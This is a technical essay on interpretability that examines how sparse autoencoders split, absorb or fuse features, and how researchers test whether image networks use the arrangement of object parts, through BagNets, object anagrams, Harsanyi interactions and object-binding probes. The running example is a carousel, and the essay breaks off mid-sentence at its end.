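### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more directions in its dictionary than the layer has dimensions. An encoder computes the weights from the activation, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds a constant vector. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its weight, is called a latent. Training minimises

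‖z − ẑ‖² + λS(v)

where ẑ is the rebuilt activation, S(v) measures how many latents are active or how strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions simply keep the k largest weights. In both cases, training tries to describe each activation with few latents. This needn't produce small units, because if fewer latents are active, each may have to cover more.

SAEs of different sizes produce different latents. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an earlier case involving base64, which writes computer data as letters and digits. A single latent for base64 text split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

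In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It may not fire on "short" because the latent for "short" already carries the information about the first letter. Someone who looked only at the general latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the S.

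Feature splitting divides a concept into kinds rather than parts, as when a feature for base64 text splits into features for letters and digits. A larger dictionary might therefore separate carousels at night from carousels by day, without dividing the carousel into lights, poles and seats.

Some methods deliberately look for finer concepts within a broader one. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with an image model trained on labelled concepts such as "contains vegetables". They apply SAEs to the model's internal vectors for one concept, which can reveal finer concepts, such as onions and carrots, that nobody labelled. They then use these finer concepts as labels to train a new model. Because the new model is trained to represent them separately, it is not evidence that the original model did.

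A method can also make the opposite error. If it assigns one vector to "car", it may average together near and distant cars even if the network distinguishes them. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) write in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that 50 to 100 training pictures are enough to hide smaller sub-concepts in this way. They instead compute a vector for each picture and study how the vectors group. In six vision networks, they found sub-concepts as well as overlaps between concepts that people consider distinct, such as cars and trucks.

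### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers had hoped that a sufficiently large SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). To test this, they trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of active latents per token (a word or piece of a word) stayed between 35 and 44, while the average rebuilding error fell from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest.

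SAE stitching compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent repeats information the smaller SAE already had.

Trying every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues divided the larger SAE's latents into two groups by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The rest were reconstruction latents, which they could swap for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

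Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smallest SAE was incomplete. The exact number of novel latents is less informative, because it depends on a similarity threshold that is a rule of thumb. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for two SAEs trained on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. But between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, so most of the novelty seems to come from the difference in size.

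Swapping reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents, although Leask and colleagues describe its effect on the error inconsistently. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined concepts as well as split them.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the directions of another SAE. It rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words starting with a capital E, among others.

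Leask and colleagues then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

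This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often combine simpler ones. But "Einstein" may be more than its components, since the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. The components may also depend on the dictionary size chosen for the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the canonical units, and they are unsure whether any exist.

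### Why fewer active latents can mean larger units

Leask and colleagues give an example of how a larger SAE can combine features. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square would activate only one.

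Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, but the one with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours the combinations once the dictionary has enough latents for them, even though the network in the example represents colour and shape separately. If the inputs also varied across three sizes, the choice would be between nine latents with three active per input and 27 latents with one active.

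The same thing can happen when the penalty is the sum of the weights instead of the number of active latents. If "blue" has a weight of 3 and "square" has a weight of 4, the sum is 7. If their directions are perpendicular, a single "blue square" latent needs a weight of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this for two latents.

The mistake would not show up in the rebuilding error. If the network instead gave each of the nine combinations its own independent direction, a dictionary of six latents would make the opposite mistake, and the error would be high because six latents could not rebuild all nine. A low error therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's concepts are as simple as the network's own.

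### The same count for a carousel

None of these studies tested a carousel, so applying the argument to one is an inference. The imaginary network from earlier has separate numbers for lights, poles and seats. It gave (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2) for the three patches, which add up to (4, 3, 2) for the whole picture. If every carousel has the three parts in these proportions and the parts never appear elsewhere, an SAE could have either three latents, one for each part, or one fused "carousel" latent in the direction of (4, 3, 2).

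| Input to the SAE | Three part latents | One fused latent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Exact, 3 active | Exact, 1 active |
| Lights patch | Exact, 1 active | 45% of squared length missing |
| Pole patch | Exact, 1 active | 69% missing |
| Seat patch | Exact, 1 active | 86% missing |

For whole pictures, the fused latent saves two active latents and takes up less of the dictionary, so parts that always occur together can fuse even in a small dictionary. Combining colours and shapes, by contrast, required nine latents instead of six. For patches, with the same network, the fused latent saves nothing and reconstructs them poorly, so training would favour the parts.

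In real pictures the proportions vary, so a single fused latent would leave some error, and a large dictionary might contain several, such as one for brightly lit carousels and one for carousels with many seats. Poles also appear in street scenes, so the dictionary would probably need a separate pole latent. If the fused latent still represented the carousels, the pole latent would not activate on them. This would be absorption, and an explanation based on the pole latent would wrongly omit the carousels' poles.

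In the late layers of a real classifier, each patch's activation also contains information from the surrounding area. A patch showing a carousel's lights might therefore carry a signal for the whole carousel, which a patch-based method could find as a single concept. But ACE, CRAFT and MCD all start from segments, crops or patches, so finding parts with them is weak evidence that the network separates those parts. A "carousel" latent from an SAE trained on whole-picture vectors would likewise be weak evidence that the network combines the parts.

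### Attempts to stabilise the units

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep general latents general. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 also had to rebuild the activation by themselves, as did three larger portions. A "starts with S" latent among the first 2,048 is then less likely to stay inactive on "short" while a more specific latent later in the dictionary represents that word, because the later latent is unavailable when the first 2,048 rebuild the activation alone.

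Jin and colleagues' own method, C2R, adds a penalty calculated over many inputs at once. Each latent contributes the square root of the sum of its squared weights over those inputs. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in four inputs. If one latent covers all four, the total is √4 = 2. If two latents cover two inputs each, the total is √2 + √2, or about 2.8. An ordinary penalty on the sum of the weights would be 4 in both cases. C2R applies its added penalty to each latent paired with the one most similar in direction. The penalty weakens as the two directions become less similar, so that unrelated concepts don't merge.

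Both approaches reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over five training runs, the absorption rate was 0.19 for a standard SAE, 0.07 for C2R and 0.04 for the Matryoshka SAE. In the same comparison, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.960 for how faithfully it rebuilt activations and C2R scored 0.963, where 1 is perfect. That difference is small, though Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka SAEs rebuild activations less faithfully.

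The evidence that C2R reduces splitting is weaker. The test measured how many latents were needed to detect a word's first letter. The average was 1.10 for the standard SAE, which left little splitting to remove, and 1.04 for C2R. The margins of error overlap.

These methods add new biases to the existing ones. C2R uses a penalty that pushes similar directions towards right angles, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may suppress concepts that are distinct but have similar directions. The parts of a carousel could well be such concepts. If a C2R dictionary merged them, the cause might be the penalty rather than the network's structure.

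Another response is to let a concept be a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-2 latents for the days of the week form a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so treating each day as a separate concept would miss how the days are related. One subspace could represent the whole week, but someone would still have to decide which latents belong together. A subspace with too many dimensions could also cover most of what the layer represents.

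Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. When they used a single latent to predict properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, no dictionary size was best for all eight datasets. Their advice is sensible for someone who wants to detect or change something in a network. But following it means giving up the separateness claim, because the same network can then have a different list of concepts for each task. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on carousel lights can reasonably choose settings that produce parts, but should not then cite those parts as a discovery about the network.

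## Part concepts and holistic concepts: testing whether arrangement matters

A list of a carousel's lights, poles and seats leaves out their arrangement. The lights run along the roof, the poles hang below it and the seats hang on the poles. The list may be complete if the network doesn't use this arrangement, but it is incomplete if the network does, however well the method chose the parts.

A part concept covers one part of an object, and a network can detect it without the others. A holistic concept covers the whole object, and detecting it depends on how the parts are arranged. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) make a similar distinction for shapes in *Learning Object Focused Attention*. A rabbit's ears are a local property and may be enough to identify the animal, whereas a holistic property depends on both the parts and how they fit together. Moving the parts shows which kind of concept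 a network uses, because its answer stays the same if it uses only part concepts and changes if it uses a holistic one.

In the imaginary networks from earlier, the lights, pole and seat contributed 4, 3 and 2 to the carousel score. The table adds two networks that respond to arrangement.

| Imaginary network | Score with parts in place | Score with parts moved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for lights, poles and seats | 9 | 9 |
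| One shared quantity, "piece of a carousel" | 9 | 9 |
| Separate detectors, plus 5 if the lights are above the seats | 14 | 9 |
| One detector for the complete arrangement | 9 | 0 |

Moving the parts only shows whether anything besides their presence affects the output. It can't settle the separateness claim, that each concept is a unit inside the network, because the network with one shared quantity keeps its score without having separate detectors, and the score of the network with the bonus falls even though it has them.

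People also use "holistic" for any label that names a whole object, such as "carousel". But a network could compute its carousel score by adding up scores for the separate parts, and it would then give a heap of carousel parts the same score as a carousel. In philosophy, holism about concepts is the thesis that the content of a concept depends on its relations to other concepts, so nobody could have the concept "seat" without having others, such as "sitting". Rearranging the parts of a picture doesn't test this thesis, which is about meaning.

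What counts as a part also depends on scale. A wheel is part of a bicycle, but a wheel detector might need a rim around a set of spokes, and moving whole wheels would leave that arrangement intact. A test that moves pieces of a given size therefore shows only whether the arrangement of those pieces matters.

### Important concepts in random places

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether Inception-V3 could recognise a class from its important concepts alone, without the object's structure. For each of their 100 classes, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank canvas. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these stitched images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% for more than half of the classes. The paper gives chance accuracy as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. The paper's figure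 is probably the fraction 0.001 with a percent sign added by mistake.

An accuracy of 40% is 400 times chance, which is strong evidence that Inception-V3 can often classify images correctly without the arrangement of large parts. Some of the examples are easy, though, because zebra skin or the pattern of a king snake was enough for a correct answer, and a surface pattern looks much the same wherever it appears. Recognizing a carousel depends more on structure, so the zebra result is weak evidence about carousels.

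The low accuracy on some classes is hard to interpret because stitched images lack the background and the less important parts as well as the usual arrangement. Any of these losses could explain the errors. Ghorbani and colleagues did not make a second set of images with the same segments in their usual places, which would have isolated the effect of arrangement.

Accuracy can also hide an effect of arrangement. In the table above, moving the parts lowers the carousel score from 14 to 9 in the network with the bonus, but the network still classifies the image as "carousel" if no other class scores more than 9. The stitched images show that the arrangement is often unnecessary for a correct answer, but it may still affect the score.

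### Classifiers that cannot use arrangement

Ghorbani and colleagues compared their result with an earlier finding about networks that cannot relate distant parts to each other at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built these networks, called BagNets, by modifying a ResNet-50. Each position in a BagNet's last grid layer receives information from only a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, while the whole picture is 224 pixels wide. The network computes how strongly each square supports each class and takes the average:

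score for class c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

where eᵢ is the evidence for class c in square i, and n is the number of squares. The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum, so moving the squares around does not change the score as long as each square stays intact. Brendel and Bethge point out an odd consequence. For a classifier of this kind, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle don't affect what the wheels contribute.

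BagNets did surprisingly well anyway. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, an early deep network. The most informative squares showed how. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish that people tend to hold up for the camera, by fingers in front of a greenish background, and they identified grooms mainly by where the suit meets the neck.

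These results show that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning how parts fit together. Other networks might still learn it, so Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people find many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. This comparison may somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may not be the features that matter to human vision. The small drop in accuracy is still good evidence that VGG-16 relies mainly on which local features are present.

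The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. The scrambling algorithm does not work for ResNets or for DenseNets, another deep design, and Brendel and Bethge say nobody fully understands why. When they covered parts of pictures instead, distant parts affected each other's contribution very little in VGG-16 but more in deeper networks. Covering small patches also did less harm to the deeper networks, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that they use larger spatial relationships.

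### Rearranged silhouettes

A network that can recognise shape may still ignore it in photographs, because they contain so much texture. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used animal silhouettes, which have no texture. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This preserves most of the outline, but the halves no longer fit together as one animal. People became worse at recognising the animals, but the networks did not.

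The flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement. Networks may also recognise so few of the original silhouettes that rearranging them can't lower accuracy much. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, mentions a finding of about 40% accuracy on silhouettes of objects and describes performance on animals as poor.

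An earlier study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, avoided this problem by starting from silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. Rearranging the parts reduced people's accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels. Changing the fine detail of the outline while keeping the overall shape made the networks fail, but people still recognized the objects easily. The study concludes that these networks encode local edges and the relations between them, but not how the edges fit together as a whole.

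This is convincing for convolutional networks trained to classify objects, but not all convolutional networks have this limitation. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained on faces, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes to both individual features and the layout of the face. Nearly all faces have the same parts, so learning the layout helps a network more in telling people apart than in telling a zebra from a fish.

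### Why a drop in accuracy is ambiguous

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which make it easier for distant parts of a picture to influence each other. A vision transformer divides the picture into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a vector. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, so the first layer can already combine information from opposite corners.

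A network may be able to use the arrangement of an object's parts without relying on it much. Trivedy and colleagues cut pictures into square pieces, shuffled them, and tested whether a standard vision transformer could identify which of 20 kinds of object were present. Its performance hardly dropped, although they judged the objects unrecognisable to people with as few as four pieces. They then trained transformers with an additional objective that encouraged each patch on an object to attend equally to the other patches of that kind of object and to ignore the rest of the picture. Shuffling caused a large drop in these transformers' performance.

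Trivedy and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of a better grasp of overall shape. That may be right, but shuffling also cuts through small parts, creates false edges and produces pictures unlike any in the training data. These effects could lower accuracy even in a network with no holistic concepts. If a network's answers survive shuffling, it clearly doesn't need the arrangement to reach them, but a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret.

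### Two objects from the same pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of parts. Each test item, called an object anagram, is a pair of images made from the same 16 square pieces in a four-by-four grid. For example, the pieces may show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

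Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates a picture from random noise by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for a wolf with the pieces in their original order and once for an elephant with the pieces rearranged. They moved the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the sum to remove some noise. Each step therefore brought the picture closer to both animals. The prompts asked for paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that the two animals would look alike in style.

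The test used 72 pairs of images covering nine kinds of animal. For networks that score ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Doshi and colleagues gave each animal the highest score among its classes and took the highest-scoring animal as the network's answer. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which a network gets both images right. Random guessing would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that only detected which pieces were present would score 0, because it would give both images in a pair the same answer, which could be correct for only one of them.

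Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table shows some of the results, with the percentages converted into pairs.

| Network | How it learned | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three BagNets | ImageNet labels | 1.4% to 5.5% | 1 to 4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labelled pictures | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Pictures without labels | 61.11% | 44 |
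| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Matching pictures with text | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, a vision transformer | Matching pictures with text | 77.78% | 56 |

The best networks came close to human performance. Human participants saw each image for three quarters of a second, then saw a pattern of random noise, and then chose from nine icons.

Rearranging the pieces changes what lies along the joins between them, so a network might recognise an animal from the joins alone. The BagNets test for this, since their squares can straddle a join. The BagNet with the largest squares got four pairs right, slightly more than guessing would produce, so the joins may provide some information. But four pairs is far too few to explain a score of 56.

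The clearest comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 networks, which have the same basic design and similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.35% for the one that learned from labels and 74.96% for SigLIP). Yet SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement, and a transformer isn't necessarily sensitive to it. What the network learned from must matter a great deal.

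The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the test by Doshi and colleagues, SigLIP classified images by comparing them with text prompts, while the other ViT-B/16 used an ordinary classifier. SigLIP's captioned training pictures also probably included many more paintings of animals than ImageNet does. A network that classifies painted animals poorly will miss pairs even if it is sensitive to arrangement, so a low CSS is weaker evidence than a high one. CSS also has a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, which fits this worry because both may partly measure how well a network classifies unusual pictures.

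CSS also differs from shape bias, an older measure of how often a network classifies pictures by shape when the cues conflict, as in the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Training on pictures with altered textures increased shape bias but had little or no effect on CSS. Across the 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64. A network can increase its shape bias by relying less on texture, without getting any better at recognising how an object's parts fit together. Shape bias alone therefore does not show that a classifier has holistic concepts.

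### Where arrangement enters the network

Doshi and colleagues restricted DINOv2-B/14's attention in one layer at a time to find out how it solved the anagrams. The network divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only to patches farther away. The class token, a separate vector that summarises the whole picture, could always attend to everything.

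Allowing only nearby attention sharply reduced CSS, with the largest drop in the middle layers, while allowing only distant attention made almost no difference. The ViT-B/16 with the low score depended less on distant attention. Since the class token could still collect information from every patch, DINOv2 apparently needs its patches to exchange information before the network summarises them.

Two steps are only 28 pixels, though, and each of the 16 pieces of an anagram is 64 pixels wide, so the restriction also blocked some of the exchange within a single piece. The lower score therefore doesn't show by itself that the important exchange is between pieces. The other condition doesn't show that nearby attention is unnecessary either, because the remaining layers could still use it.

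In a second analysis, Doshi and colleagues measured the similarity between the activations for two images at each layer, using 60 pairs of each of three types. This avoids the worry about how the networks give their answers, because they did not have to name any animals. The table shows the results near the end of two networks.

| Pair of images | EVA-CLIP G/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pieces, different animals | Low similarity | Highest similarity |
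| Different pieces, different animals | Equally low | Lowest |
| Different pieces, same animal | Highest similarity | Slightly above the lowest |

In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images with the same pieces were the most similar, as in ResNet-50. The animal began to affect similarity just after the middle of the network, and by the last layers shared pieces no longer had an effect. ResNet-50 never changed in this way. Across all the networks, those with higher CSS had last-layer activations that depended more on the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less on the pieces (−0.70).

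This supports the view that the high scores reflect a real difference in how networks represent objects. Since the animals differ only in how the same pieces fit together, a representation that groups wolves with other wolves and separates a wolf from its matching elephant must depend on arrangement.

A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated information about where patches are from information about what they contain. In networks with high CSS, the spatial information stayed intact into deeper layers, while the content information increasingly reflected each patch's surroundings. Removing the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers made CSS collapse. This agrees with the attention results, but it comes from the same group and has so far appeared only as a conference abstract.

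### What a list of parts can miss

A list of parts may cover most of what an older convolutional classifier uses. The stitched images support this for Inception-V3, and the scrambled pictures support it for VGG-16. The claim is less certain for ResNet-50, which recognised 12 anagram pairs when guessing would have produced about one.

Since ACE only shows a network separate segments, it would probably return a list of lights, poles and seats for SigLIP too, whether or not SigLIP also responds to their arrangement. Someone comparing SigLIP with Inception-V3 through such lists could wrongly conclude that they recognise carousels in the same way.

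The age and design of a network are only rough guides to whether arrangement affects its output, as the face networks and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels show. It is safer to test the specific network and class. For the carousel, one could cut pictures into pieces and compare the class score when the pieces are in place with the score when they are shuffled. Both versions should have the same small gaps between the pieces, so that the new edges affect both scores about equally. Comparing scores instead of labels would reveal effects too small to change the predicted label. Even with the gaps, a clear drop after shuffling would need a follow-up, because a shuffled carousel is an unusual picture and that alone could lower the score.

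A network that is clearly sensitive to arrangement may still have part concepts. In the imaginary network with the bonus, the list of lights, poles and seats is correct except that it omits the bonus. The networks trained on faces detected changes to features as well as to layout, and EVA-CLIP's early layers responded mainly to the pieces before later layers responded to the animal. Its middle layers might recognise ears and trunks separately and then combine them, or they might go from small patches to whole animals without forming any unit that people would call a part. Object anagrams can't distinguish these possibilities. Doshi and colleagues say their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly examine how networks build objects from parts. They also warn that the diffusion model limits which arrangements the test covers, and that the set of images is small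 by current standards.

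## Testing whether the network joins parts into one object

A network that can distinguish a wolf from an elephant made of the same pieces must combine the pieces somewhere, but its answers don't show where. The combination might be detectable in the output, if several parts together affect it by more than the sum of their separate effects. It might be detectable in the activations of single patches, if they carry information about which other patches belong to the same object. Or it might be detectable between layers, if part concepts in one layer feed into a concept of the whole object in a later one.

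### Parts that count for more together

Suppose someone hides different parts of a carousel and records the carousel score each time. Let v(T) be the score when only the parts in the set T are visible. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of parts S, a quantity from game theory, is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. It measures what the complete set adds beyond everything its smaller groups add.

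Suppose a picture scores 1 when only one of the three parts (lights, poles or seats) is visible, 2 when any two are visible, and 0 when all three are hidden. The interaction between lights and poles is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the picture scores 3 with all three visible, the triple interaction is 3 − (2 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 0, so the network just adds up the parts. If it scores 9, the triple interaction is 9 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 6, and those six points appear only when all three parts are visible.

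The triple interaction equals the interaction between lights and poles with the seats visible, minus the same interaction with the seats hidden. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) lists this property, which makes the triple interaction easier to interpret. In the example with a score of 9, the difference is (9 − 2 − 2 + 1) − (2 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 6.

The interactions of all the groups always add up to the network's output. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that this also holds for every partly hidden version of an input. The proof uses only the definition of an interaction, so it would also work for an untrained network. This match is therefore not evidence that the network contains the interactions.

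Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, test whether interactions behave as concepts should. Their networks classified handwritten digits, faces, birds, tables of numbers and 3D point clouds of objects. People typically marked 8 to 10 parts in each image or point cloud. Ten parts form 1,024 possible groups, but only about 20 to 80 groups per input had an effect more than 5% as large as the strongest group's.

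The same groups also recurred. With a stricter cut-off of 10%, the 30 to 100 most frequent groups usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong groups in an input of the same class. A random 100 out of 1,024 groups would cover about 10%. When Li and Zhang compared two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's strong groups were also strong in the other, and the overlap was highest for the strongest groups. For random groups, it was usually below 5%.

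Training on wrongly labelled data made the groups recur less, although the interactions still added up to the output. The algebra therefore doesn't explain the recurrence, which is good evidence that interactions capture regularities in how these networks respond. It is weaker evidence about their internal structure, because two networks that give similar outputs will have similar interactions however they compute those outputs. Li and Zhang say it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network.

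Interactions among many parts are also more sensitive to small changes in the picture. Li and Zhang tested this in a VGG-16 trained to recognise the digit three, using small changes designed to mislead the network. Their sensitivity measure rose from 0.81 for single parts to 14.89 for groups of six. The formula for six parts adds and subtracts 64 scores, so small changes can accumulate. An interaction covering a whole carousel, including its roof, floor, lights, poles and seats, is therefore one of the hardest to measure reliably.

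### Interactions without a joined object

A network can have a positive triple interaction without joining the parts. The table compares four imaginary networks that treat the three parts alike.

| Imaginary network | All hidden | One part visible | Two visible | All visible | Pair interaction | Triple interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the parts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds up the parts, plus 6 for the full set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
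| Gives the full score for any one part | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Adds up the parts, minus 2 if anything is hidden | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The network that gives the full score for any one part has a triple interaction of 3, even though it doesn't need to combine parts. This happens because the parts are interchangeable evidence, as the pair interactions of −3 show. This kind of overlap may also explain why Li and Zhang found, oddly, that the combination of a motorbike's handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the motorbike score. Li and Zhang describe a refinement that separates "any of these parts" from "all of these parts".

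In the last network, the triple interaction of 2 comes entirely from the way the parts were hidden. Blank patches make a picture look unusual, and here that lowers the score by two points whether one part is blank or all three are. Li and Zhang replaced hidden parts of faces and birds with the average pixel values of the dataset, hidden pixels of digits with zero, and hidden points with the centre of the point cloud. All of these choices can affect the measured interactions. For example, a carousel seat filled with an average colour still has the outline of a seat, so the network may still detect it, which would raise the scores for pairs and shrink the triple interaction.

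The best check is to hide the parts in several ways, for example with a flat colour, a blur and a plausible continuation of the background. If the triple interaction is 6 with grey patches and 0 with continued background, the grey patches probably caused the interaction.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Li and Zhang used the logarithm of the odds of the correct class, but some related methods use its probability. If the log-odds are −3 with everything hidden and each visible part adds 2, the triple interaction is 0 for log-odds and −0.48 for probabilities.

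Even a genuine interaction between parts doesn't show where in the network they are joined. Six extra points could come from a "whole carousel" unit in a middle layer, or from a final step that adds 6 once three separate detectors have all responded. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network built to avoid this uncertainty. Each of its units outputs zero if any of the input parts it covers is masked, so an interaction can be traced to particular units. Ordinary classifiers such as Inception-V3 have no such guarantee.

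Hiding parts also doesn't test their arrangement. In the earlier imaginary network with a bonus, the lights, poles and seats contributed 4, 3 and 2 points, plus 5 if the lights were above the seats. The interaction between lights and seats is 11 − 4 − 2 = 5, and the triple interaction is 0, so the method correctly finds that the bonus involves only the lights and seats. But a network that gave the 5 extra points for lights and seats anywhere in the picture would produce the same numbers. Telling the two networks apart would require repeating the measurement with the lights no longer above the seats. The interaction would then fall to 0 in the first network and stay at 5 in the second.

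### Patches that belong together

In a picture of two carousels side by side, a network could detect every light, pole and seat without recording which carousel each one belongs to. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "object binding". In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for binding by training probes to tell, from the activations of two image patches, whether both patches belonged to the same object. The pictures came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects.

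The most successful probe was quadratic:

probability of "same object" = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two activations, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned number, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The matrix lets the probe multiply entries of one activation by entries of the other. A linear probe can only give each patch a score and add the two scores. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for patches of the left carousel and −1 for patches of the right one. Multiplying the two patches' numbers gives 1 if they belong to the same carousel and −1 if they don't. Adding them gives 2 or −2 for the same carousel and 0 for different ones, so no single threshold can separate the two cases.

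Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows how much better the quadratic probe did on four large vision transformers.

| Network | How it learned | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Pictures without labels | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
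| CLIP ViT-L | Matching pictures with text | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The probe removed almost two thirds of the errors for DINOv2-Large but only about an eighth for MAE. Since all four networks are transformers of similar design, the difference probably comes mostly from training. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe also beat probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an object and then compared the assignments. The activations therefore seem to carry information about which object a patch belongs to, as well as what kind of object it is.

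Layers at different depths differ in how well they keep objects apart. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance in the early layers and by individual object in the middle ones. In the late layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object. The demonstration is small and uses made-up scenes, but it shows how a claim about binding can hold for some layers of a network and not others.

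### How far binding reaches

Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe can score well without detecting objects as wholes. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches of the same object, and fitted the curve

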